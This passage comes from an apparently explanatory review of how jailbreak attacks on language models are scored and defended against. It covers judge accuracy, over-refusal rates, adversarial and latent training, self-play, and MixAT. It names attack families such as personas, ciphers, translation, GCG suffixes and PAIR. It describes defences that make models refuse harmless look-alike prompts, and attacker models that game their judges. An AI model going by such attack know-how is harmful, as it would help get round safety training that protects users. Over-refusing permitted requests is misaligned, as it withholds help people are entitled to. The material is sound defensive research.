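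To check the scores, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. The average scores from StrongREJECT and the classifier supplied with *HarmBench* were each within about 0.02 of the human average.

The older judges overstated success so badly partly because jailbreaks damage the answers. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so any drop in quality had to come from lost ability. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

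### How often judges agree with people

Luo and Han compared four newer judges with their own reading of 500 replies. They report accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both sides call half the replies successful, they agree half the time by luck, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64.

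| Judge | Accuracy, no defence | Kappa, no defence | Accuracy, with defences | Kappa, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* judge | 82.0% | 0.64 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 with a scoring prompt | 81.4% | 0.64 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% | 0.38 | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 0.34 | 78.7% | 0.57 |

Even the best of the four judges disagreed with Luo and Han on almost one in five undefended replies. That probably overstates its error in ordinary use, because Luo and Han took four of their ten batches from experiments where the automatic labels already looked doubtful. They also did all the labelling themselves. Their figures are more useful for choosing among these judges than for correcting a published success rate.

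In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make the judge's task easier by removing material that the disguise added to the reply. One language-model agent cuts the reply into small units of meaning, and another picks out those that relate to the original request. Two more agents score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and their comments guide a new selection. This repeats until a combined score stops improving or the program reaches its limit of rounds. A final agent sees only the request and the selected evidence and decides whether the evidence fully answers the request.

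To build a test set, the researchers applied 11 jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, sent the results to GPT-4o mini and discarded replies with obvious refusal phrases. People labelled the remaining 330. A reply counted as a success if the model had understood the request and given a complete, clear and relevant answer, and 73 did. JailMeter's verdicts matched the labels on 97.27% of the replies.

The table compares it with four existing judges. The first column shows the success rate each judge would have reported on essentially the same replies, inferred from the published precision and recall.

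| Judge | Replies called successful | Real successes caught (recall) | "Success" verdicts that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | | |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% | 93% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 35% | 85% | 53% |
| StrongREJECT | about 8% | 26% | 69% |
| *JailbreakRadar* | 92% | 99% | 24% |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | None given |

Llama Guard still had an accuracy of 78%, because 78% of the replies were not successes. Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a judge when one outcome is much more common than the other.

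JailMeter had an advantage in this comparison because its final agent applies nearly the same definition of success as the people who labelled the replies. StrongREJECT gives partial credit, which is a poor fit for a yes-or-no test. Three annotators agreed closely on a sample of 100 replies (a kappa of 0.86), so people can apply the definition consistently. Whether it is the right definition depends on the harm. It would count half an answer to a dangerous technical question as safe, even though that could be a serious failure.

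A judge's behaviour also depends on the language model that runs it. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than the GPT-4o mini used for the table, precision and recall both fell to zero. They think the stronger model applied already strict criteria even more strictly. JailMeter's own accuracy dropped to 91% with GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the model behind a judge should therefore rescore the old replies before claiming an improvement.

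### What judging errors do to the result

Let s be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. As Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the expected measured rate is

h × s + f × (1 − s).

For a well-defended model, false alarms can outnumber real successes. If s is 1%, h is 90% and f is 5%, the measured rate is about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the reported successes are mistakes. Repeated tries make this worse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies at random would report a success for 63% of requests after 100 tries each, even if the model never helped. When successes are this rare, people should read all of them, which is usually feasible.

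Missed successes weaken a finding of no successful attacks in the same way. If a judge catches only 26% of successful attacks and finds none in 300 prompts, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 4%, instead of the 1% it would be if the judge caught them all.

A developer who knows h and f can rearrange the formula to estimate s, but h and f can change with the model and the attack. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. It reports 60% for the first model because it misreads more safe replies as harmful than harmful replies as safe, and 46% for the second because it does the reverse. They also cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that two kinds of judge often misread safe replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

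Even a perfect judge gives a misleading result if the requests are not harmful. *JailbreakRadar* reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten underlying prompts and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

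### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model refuses. XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 such prompts. For a filter, the equivalent of the over-refusal rate is the false-positive rate.

Luo and Han used XSTest to check three combinations of defences on two small recent models. Without defences, neither model refused any of the prompts. On GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest combination stopped every attack that had worked before, but it also blocked 7.6% of the harmless prompts. A lighter pair of filters reduced attack success by 90% and blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Someone who saw only the attack results would pick the strongest combination without knowing about the extra refusals.

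Luo and Han also measured the general quality of answers with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. The ranking reversed on this test, with the most protective combination raising GPT-5.4 mini's score by 1.4% and the lighter pair lowering it by 6.3%. They conclude that the extra refusals don't noticeably harm users, since many involved extreme cases such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. But a measure of general quality can easily miss over-refusal, so developers need to test for both.

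Testers also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless prompts in each disguise (the over-refusal rate). Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in Base64. If it also refuses 90% of harmless ones, it has mostly learned to reject the encoding. If it refuses only 5% of them, it is probably responding to what the request means. A developer might accept a blanket refusal of Base64, which few users need in conversation, but refusing everything in Zulu would shut out the people who speak it.

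## Training a model on adversarial prompts

A developer who has a suite of attack prompts and a way to score the model's answers can also train the model on those prompts. The simplest method is to write a safe answer to each prompt, mix these pairs into general training data, and fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the mixture. This makes the model more likely to give the safe answer to each attack prompt.

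Training on an adversarial prompt paired with a refusal doesn't teach the model why it should refuse, so it could learn to refuse based on the prompt's style. To prevent this, the training data also needs harmless prompts in a similar style, paired with helpful answers.

WildJailbreak pairs each plain harmful request with a detailed refusal written by GPT-3.5, and uses the same refusal for the disguised versions of that request. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one.

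### The WildJailbreak experiments

*WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no chat or safety training. It used about 300,000 general examples from Tulu2Mix, a public collection, after removing every example that contained a refusal. Some of the removed examples refused at first and then complied, so a model couldn't learn a consistent rule from them. It added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four types, and then repeated the training with some types left out.

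All figures in the table are percentages except those in the last column. The persona templates come from Do Anything Now, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of ten.

| Training data | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Persona templates that worked | Plain harmless prompts refused | Disguised harmless prompts refused | MT-Bench |
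|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 5.84 |
| General data as published | 20.8 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 5.87 |
| No refusals, plus older public safety data | 66.0 | 67.7 | 27.3 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 6.10 |
| No refusals, plus all four WildJailbreak types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 6.29 |
| No refusals, plus harmful types only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 6.06 |
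| No refusals, plus plain types only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 6.21 |
| No refusals, plus disguised types only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6.16 |

With all four types, the model answered 1.7% of the disguised harmful requests, compared with 71.0% without any safety data. General ability hardly suffered, as the MT-Bench score rose and the win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 75.9% to 74.6%. A 13-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

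After training only on plain harmful requests, the model learned to refuse them but still answered 57.5% of the disguised ones. Training only on disguised requests left a smaller gap, with the model answering 20.8% of the plain ones.

The model trained only on harmful prompts resisted disguised attacks best, but it also refused 54.4% of the 250 disguised harmless prompts. It refused 10.0% of plain harmless prompts, close to the rate for the other models, so a test using only plain prompts would have missed the problem.

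The harmless look-alikes may also have helped against attacks from outside the dataset. Persona templates worked 36.7% of the time on the model trained only on harmful prompts and 14.0% of the time on the model also trained on the look-alikes. Perhaps a model that can't rely on a prompt's style has to find the request inside it. This is a guess, since the two training mixtures may also have differed in size.

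The model trained on the older public safety data answered more plain harmful requests than the model trained without safety data. Much of the older data consists of pairs of answers that people compared. The researchers suspect that the preferred answer was often only the less bad of the two, and so a poor example to imitate.

They also varied the amount of data. As few as 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to respond suitably more than 95% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts.

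The WildJailbreak test set contains no new families of attack, so the 14.0% for persona templates is a better guide to attacks from other sources than the 1.7%. The starting model also had no safety training, so it had far more room for improvement than a current chat model would.

### The worst-case objective

Fine-tuning on a fixed suite reduces the model's average loss over the listed prompts. Adversarial training aims at the worst case instead. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, describe its original form as a game over a classifier. An attacker adds noise to the input to make the classifier's error as large as possible, and the defender trains the classifier to keep the error small even then. For jailbreaks, the objective is

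min_θ E_(x, y)∼D [ max_(x′ ∈ A(x)) L(θ, x′, y) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- D is the collection of training pairs. Each pair has a plain request x and the answer y that the developer wants, which is a refusal if x is harmful and a helpful answer if it isn't.
- E is the average over those pairs.
- A(x) is the set of prompts that an attacker is allowed to make from x, for example by adding a persona or translating it, and x′ is one of them.
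- L(θ, x′, y) is the loss, usually −log p(y | x′), where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x′. The loss is small when the wanted answer is likely.

For each request, the inner part finds the disguise that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss across all requests under those disguises.

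Suppose a request has ten possible disguises, and the model refuses with probability 90% under nine of them and 1% under the tenth. The loss is about 0.11 for each of the nine and 4.61 for the tenth. The average is 0.56, and most of it comes from the tenth, so ordinary fine-tuning would also mainly correct that weakness. But if the tenth disguise is missing from the suite, the average is only 0.11 and training has almost nothing to correct. Searching for the worst case is valuable because it may find disguises that nobody listed.

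For a classifier, A(x) can be a simple set, such as all noise below a certain strength. The ways to disguise a sentence have no such boundary, so the loss on the worst prompt found is only a lower limit on how badly the model can fail. Training can reduce the loss on that prompt without changing the true worst case.

### One round of the loop

In practice, developers approximate the objective by repeating a cycle:

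1. An attacker, usually a program, takes a harmful request, such as one for a letter to defraud a bank's customers, and tries several disguises on the current model.
2. A judge compares each reply with the plain request and decides which replies gave prohibited help.
3. The developer adds the successful prompts to the training set with refusals as the answers, along with harmless prompts in similar disguises.
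4. The training program updates the model on a mixture of new and old examples, since training only on the new ones could weaken what the model learned earlier.
5. The attacker searches again, this time against the updated model. Many of its old prompts now fail, so it has to find others.

A developer with a fixed suite stops after the fourth step. Fixed suites are easy to reuse, and people can inspect every prompt before training begins. Once the model resists all the prompts, however, training on them further achieves little. Regenerated attacks target the model's current weaknesses, but every round requires another search and another set of judgements.

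Repeating the cycle of attacks and fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the attacks adapt to the updated model. Zhou and colleagues criticise MART, a 2023 method that alternates automatic attacks with fine-tuning, because its new prompts resemble earlier successful ones and aren't based on how the updated model responds.

### From searching for strings to training an attacker

*HarmBench* included an early version of this defence, called R2D2, in 2024. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adversarial training against the strings that GCG finds. This training covers only one family of optimised attacks, which look very different from jailbreaks that use a persona or a translation.

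GCG also requires a lot of computation. *WildTeaming at Scale* estimates that producing 30 candidates for one request would take about 15 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, producing 30 candidates for each of the 50,050 plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak would take one processor about 86 years. WildTeaming avoids most of this computation because it doesn't need to search against the target.

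Training an attacker model can also reduce the computation needed for each prompt. The training itself takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the attacker can write each new prompt in one pass. Markasserithodi and colleagues built their attacker from Hermes 4, an open model, and used it to attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told it to rewrite a request and keep its intent, and gave it no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker wrote several versions of each request, and a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) made the versions that scored above the group's average more likely.

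The researchers then trained the defender on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had worked. An answer that complied earned a reward of 0, while a refusal earned at least 0.55, and more if it gave reasons and pointed the user towards something safe. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and there were few because the defender refused nearly every plain request and complied with nearly every rewrite. Training still raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%.

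To make the refusals consistent, the researchers sampled many answers to each rewrite, using a setting that makes replies more random, and kept the best refusal. If none of the answers was a refusal, another model wrote one. They fine-tuned the defender on these refusals, refusals of plain requests, and helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2% when the defender was tested on two sets of 100 harmful requests, using five attack methods that were not part of its training. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed attack family did not generalise in this way, which suggests that the generalisation came from the variety of the attacker's prompts. These results come from a single cycle, so they can't show whether more cycles would help. The defender also got worse at conversation, with its MT-Bench score falling from 7.42 to 5.50.

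### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles in a method they call Self-RedTeam. A round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a starting request, which may be harmful (a program that deletes government files) or harmless (one that reads public government files).
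2. The model, as attacker, reasons in private and rewrites the request. It tries to make a harmful request less obvious or a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The same model, as defender, sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before it answers.
4. A classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The defender gains reward for a safe answer and the attacker loses the same amount. If the answer is harmful, the signs reverse. The defender also gains reward for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones.
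6. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model using the rewards from both roles.

One set of parameters has to learn from opposite rewards here. Liu and colleagues found it critical to standardise the scores separately for each role before every update.

They also give a theoretical argument for the method. Let π_A be the attacker's strategy and π_D the defender's. The attacker writes a prompt y_A, the defender answers with y_D, and a reward model gives the exchange a score r between −1 and 1, where a negative score means a harmful answer. The game is

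min_(π_A) max_(π_D) E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

The argument assumes that a bare refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could push the average below zero by sending only that prompt. So at equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least 0.

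This result has three limits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. A score of 0 or more means only that the reward model rates the answer as safe. The real training also adds rewards that are not part of the simple game.

Liu and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They report that, across 14 benchmarks, self-play made models substantially more robust than safety fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks did. In models already trained with RLHF, self-play reduced attack success rates by 95% in the best case.

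Using one model as both attacker and defender saves computing power, but it may limit the range of attacks found. If the model never produces a certain disguise when attacking, it isn't trained to defend against that disguise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) raises a similar concern about human testers. It recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

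### Tuning a prompt instead of the weights

A developer can also run the loop without changing the model's parameters, by tuning text that goes in front of every user's request. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, searched for a prefix of 15 tokens. Their program alternated between improving an attack string and improving the prefix, using 25 harmful requests and a set of ordinary questions. It chose the prefix to minimise

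α × (loss on helpful answers) + (1 − α) × (loss on refusals),

so a smaller α favours safety over helpfulness. On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 70.8% to 1.8%, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly. Attackers who knew the prefix and adapted to it did much better, with success rates between 18% and 37%.

Zhou and colleagues tuned a system prompt in ordinary language. One model compared failed jailbreaks with successful ones and rewrote the failures accordingly. Another analysed why the successful ones had worked and wrote safety instructions based on its analysis. After ten rounds, the average success rate of ten attacks had fallen from 40.7% to 0.5% on GPT-3.5, but only from 75.6% to 58.5% on the open model Mistral-7B and from 64.5% to 50.6% on Vicuna-7B. The researchers think these weaker models had trouble following the more complicated instructions.

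Most of these gains came before the attacker generated any new prompts. Instructions based only on the initial suite of 80 jailbreaks had already reduced the success rate to 0.9% on GPT-3.5, 57.3% on Mistral and 55.7% on Vicuna. Ten rounds of regenerated attacks lowered it by about five more points on Vicuna and barely changed it on the other two. This result doesn't rule out larger gains from training, because a model can learn more from new attacks through its parameters than through a few lines of instructions. But a developer should measure what the fixed suite achieves before running repeated rounds of attack generation.

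### Attackers that repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker model for every success does little to encourage varied attacks. The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained this way became repetitive. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker's prompts were varied at first but later settled into a few patterns, such as requests framed as a disinformation campaign.

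In self-play, the attacker trains against a defender that also keeps learning, so a trick stops working once the defender has learned to resist it. In one study, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse. However, the study measured diversity by comparing the meanings of the prompts, so attacks on different subjects can count as diverse even if they use the same trick.

The attacker in *CHASE* also explored only part of the range of jailbreaks. Markasserithodi and colleagues list fiction, personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic pretexts among its strategies, all of which change the setting of a request rather than hide its wording. After training, the defender did slightly worse against translated requests on one of the two test sets, where the average score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The score is still low, but the rise suggests that developers who want a model to resist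 ciphers or rare languages should include them in the suite rather than count on an attacker to discover them.

### Judges that reward the wrong thing

During training, a judge's errors distort the training set as well as the score. If the judge wrongly counts a harmless exchange as a successful attack, the developer adds a harmless prompt to the training set, paired with a refusal. If it misses a successful attack, the model never trains on that prompt.

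An attacker in reinforcement learning can also exploit the judge. The easiest way to avoid a refusal is to remove the harm from the request, so that the model gives a full and fluent answer to an innocent question. Markasserithodi and colleagues guard against this by multiplying two scores:

R = S × I

S is the StrongREJECT score of the answer, and I measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Both range from 0 to 1. If a rewrite loses its harmful purpose and gets a perfect but irrelevant answer, S is 1 and I is 0. Averaging the two scores would still give this rewrite a reward of 0.5, while multiplying them gives 0.

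The second score comes from another language model, which makes errors. On 100 examples that people also rated, its scores differed from theirs by 0.169 on average. Liu and colleagues address the same problem by rewarding the attacker when the classifier gives the original and rewritten prompts the same label, harmful or harmless.

It also helps to test the finished model with a judge that had no part in training. Markasserithodi and colleagues used the standard judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Under this judge, no plain harmful requests or attacks transferred from two automated methods succeeded, but handwritten persona jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time.

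### Over-refusal after adversarial training

Markasserithodi and colleagues report that their defender refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Those prompts don't resemble attacks. On the harmless XSTest prompts that do, refusals rose, mainly for those involving fiction or role play. The training data probably explains this. The attacker's rewrites used fiction and personas and were always paired with refusals, while the harmless examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which didn't show the defender that fiction can be harmless.

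WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts guard against over-refusal. Self-RedTeam applies the same idea by also rewarding the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request that the attacker has rewritten. Liu and colleagues found that models trained this way rarely over-refused, but their ordinary conversation could get worse. To limit the damage, they mixed in fine-tuning on answers the model had written itself.

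Zhou and colleagues included in their loop 50 XSTest prompts that look harmful but are harmless, so that the defender could also learn from its mistaken refusals. GPT-3.5 refused 32.5% of the other 200 harmless prompts with no defence, 65.5% with the initial instructions and 55.0% after ten rounds. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had barely changed after five rounds, although by then it was refusing more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

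## Training methods meant to reach beyond the listed prompts

Fine-tuning and self-play both train the model on prompts already written by people or programs, which are a tiny sample of the possible disguises. A developer can instead train on what the disguises have in common. Every successful disguise moves the model's internal state from refusing to answering. It also leaves the plain request recoverable, since the answer would otherwise be useless. Finally, the answer breaks the same written policy however the user asks. Researchers have built training methods on each of these three facts.

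### Perturbing numbers instead of words

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which its layers then transform step by step. The numbers inside the layers are called activations. A program that attacks by changing words has to try many substitutions, because there is nothing halfway between two words. If it changes the embeddings or activations directly, it can calculate which small change would most increase the chance of a harmful answer.

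Continuous adversarial training takes this shortcut. As *MIXAT* (2025) describes it, a round goes as follows:

1. The program converts a plain harmful request x into its embeddings, E(x).
2. It looks for the small change δ that makes a harmful answer y most likely:

   δ* = argmax_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) log p(y | E(x) + δ)

ε is the largest change allowed. With δ* in place, the method trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. It also trains on ordinary questions and answers so that the model stays useful.

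This is the worst-case objective of adversarial training, with small numerical changes instead of written disguises. Latent adversarial training uses the same objective but applies the changes to the activations in a hidden layer.

Most of the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, so the training covers many inputs that no user could send, and it may miss some that users can. *MIXAT* shows this happening with Llama-3-8B. Continuous adversarial training cut the success rate of GCG's optimised strings from 47.5% to 7.5%, and that of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%. But it didn't help against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the whole request and revises it after each refusal. PAIR succeeded 67.5% of the time before training and 70% after, a difference of one request out of 40. The embeddings of a thoroughly rewritten request are probably too far from those of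 the plain request for a small perturbation to reach.

### Perturbing in many directions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, point to another weakness in earlier latent methods, including the one in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). These methods look for a single perturbation at a time, often one that leads to a fixed harmful answer, so the model repeatedly trains against much the same failure.

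Their method learns a whole set of perturbations at once and doesn't specify any harmful answer. The program adds a perturbation v_k to the activations in an early layer, then measures the average shift c_k that this causes in a deeper layer across a batch of harmful requests. It collects the shifts as the columns of a matrix C and adjusts the perturbations to maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm obeys

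‖C‖_* ≤ ‖c_1‖ + ‖c_2‖ + … + ‖c_K‖,

and the two sides are equal only if all the shifts are at right angles to each other. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only √2 (about 1.41) if they are identical. So the program favours perturbations that have a large effect, work across many requests and differ from one another. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of them, and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

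The harmful training prompts were all plain requests, so all seven attacks in the test were new to the model. The two that matter most here are an attack that translates the request and CodeChameleon, which encrypts it inside a coding task. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, multiplied by 100, and refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Translation | CodeChameleon | Harmless look-alikes refused |
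|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| | Four earlier latent methods | 5.6–6.4 | 18.9–20.2 | 15.4–21.5% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| | Four earlier latent methods | 4.1–4.6 | 18.7–19.2 | 27.4–38.4% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
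| | Four earlier latent methods | 9.9–11.3 | 21.4–22.8 | 3.3–4.7% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

The earlier methods generalised fairly well to translation but hardly at all to the encrypted coding task. The new method cut the CodeChameleon score by 63% to 73%. This is encouraging evidence that it can help against unseen obfuscation, but the evidence comes from a single attack, and the method's developers ran the comparison.

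It also isn't clear why the method works on encrypted requests. Chen and colleagues found that different perturbations made the model answer in other languages, in character or in code, or simply comply, and they think training against the code-like answers explains the result. But the perturbations changed how the model answers, and recognising an encrypted request seems like a separate skill. Variety among the perturbations does appear to matter. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar perturbations protected the model as well as the full set of 512, while a single targeted perturbation left it much more vulnerable.

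The models' answers to ordinary instructions barely got worse, but the models refused about two to three times as many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The increase may be larger for other kinds of prompt, because the training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts. Chen and colleagues also concede that adding perturbations explores only straight-line directions close to the model's existing activations. An unfamiliar cipher could produce activations far from any that the perturbations reach.

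### Starting from a rewritten prompt

Since small perturbations of a plain request don't reach rewritten ones, a developer can rewrite the request first and perturb the result. This is the idea behind MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces. Its training inputs have the form

x̂ = x′ + δ, with x′ ∈ R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where R(x) is the set of rewrites of the request x, and adding δ means changing the embeddings of x′. The rewrites come from PAP, which applies 40 persuasion strategies and is cheap to run. About half the training batches start from a rewrite and the rest from a plain request.

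To measure robustness, the researchers tested each model with the plain requests and six attacks, and counted a request as broken if any of these succeeded. The next table gives this measure and the rate at which each model refused the harmless XSTest prompts, both as percentages.

| Training | Zephyr-7B: requests broken | Zephyr-7B: harmless prompts refused | Llama-3-8B: requests broken | Llama-3-8B: harmless prompts refused |
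|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100 | 1.2 | 90 | 2.0 |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 77.5 | 66.4 | – | – |
| Perturbed embeddings | 67.5 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Perturbed activations, most robust version | 52.5 | 61.6 | 40 | 36.4 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 77.5 | 6.0 | 70 | 15.6 |
| Rewrites and perturbations in separate batches | 22.5 | 52.8 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 15 | 26.0 | 25 | 60.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5 | 43.6 | 15 | 52.4 |

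R2D2 stopped every GCG attack on Zephyr-7B, but persuasive rewrites still worked 65% of the time. Training on persuasive rewrites alone had the opposite result, with GCG succeeding 55% of the time. MixAT did much better than either when tested against six attacks, five of which were absent from its training. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time, and the other four unseen attacks each succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. None of the six attacks is built around a cipher or a translation, so the results provide little evidence about obfuscation.

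The figures are also imprecise. With 40 requests, a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 40%. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 20%, but the Llama result is higher, and the text gives 12.5% for Zephyr where the table has 15%. The researchers name the small samples and the randomness of both training and testing as their main limitations.

MixAT was much less effective when all the attacks were prepared in advance with the untrained model instead of generated during training. The share of requests broken rose to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama. MixAT is still cheap, and the researchers estimate that training Zephyr with it cost about $11, compared with $20 for perturbed embeddings alone and $192 for R2D2.

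MixAT's drawbacks would affect users more than the developer. The trained Llama model refused 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts, more than it did after training on perturbed embeddings alone. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that MixAT has the best balance of robustness and usefulness on every model. The developer can reduce refusals afterwards by scaling down the adapter, a small add-on to the model that stores the changes from training, but this also reduces robustness. On Zephyr, settings between half and full strength kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness.

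### Short suffixes against long ones

Adding GCG strings to MixAT's training improved robustness but raised the training time for Zephyr from about two hours to 16 on the same type of processor. Longer strings make stronger attacks but take more time to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on short strings can help models resist long ones. Their theorem implies that to defend against adversarial suffixes of length M, it can be enough to train on suffixes with length proportional to √M.

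They prove this for a system far simpler than a chatbot, a one-layer linear transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt has N examples, each of them a list of d numbers with a label, and then a query whose label the model has to predict. The attacker adds M more examples after the first N and can shift each one by up to a distance ε, so as to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If the model trains on M_train altered examples and faces M_test of them, its expected worst-case error is at most

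O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴),

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the lengths. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, M_test² grows 16-fold. Doubling the training length also makes M_train⁴ grow 16-fold, so the bound stays where it was. Because of the missing constants, this doesn't mean that ten tokens are enough against 100.

The proof also assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt and that ε grows in proportion to √d. Training has to start from a particular kind of initial state and continue indefinitely, and it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than the loss itself. The result is an upper bound on the error, so the actual error could follow a different pattern.

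Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models of seven or eight billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. In all five, GCG's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, as the theory suggests. Training on 20 tokens cut attack success by at least 30% in every experiment and took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the pattern appeared only in some models. The researchers suggest that developers may need to train on several attacks rather than one.

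The theorem covers suffixes because it extrapolates along a single quantity, the number of altered items at the end of the prompt. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and the test attack is the training attack with more items. An encoding changes the request itself, while a persona surrounds it with meaningful text. Increasing a length doesn't turn one into the other, so the proof doesn't apply to a model that was trained on personas and is then attacked with a cipher.

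Training on adversarial suffixes also reduced the success of two attacks that don't use them. With 20-token training suffixes, the success rate of DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction, fell from 76% to 0% on Vicuna-7B. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42%, but longer training suffixes didn't reduce it further, and with 50-token suffixes it was 55%. Fu and colleagues infer that attacks with and without suffixes may work differently.

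The training made the models less useful on AlpacaEval, though their win rates were still close to or above 50% against Davinci003, an old OpenAI model. If over-refusal increased, AlpacaEval would show little of the increase.

### Matching the response to the plain request

If a model refuses a harmful request when it is stated plainly, the same refusal is the right response to a disguised version. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the disguised request as it does to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two methods of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

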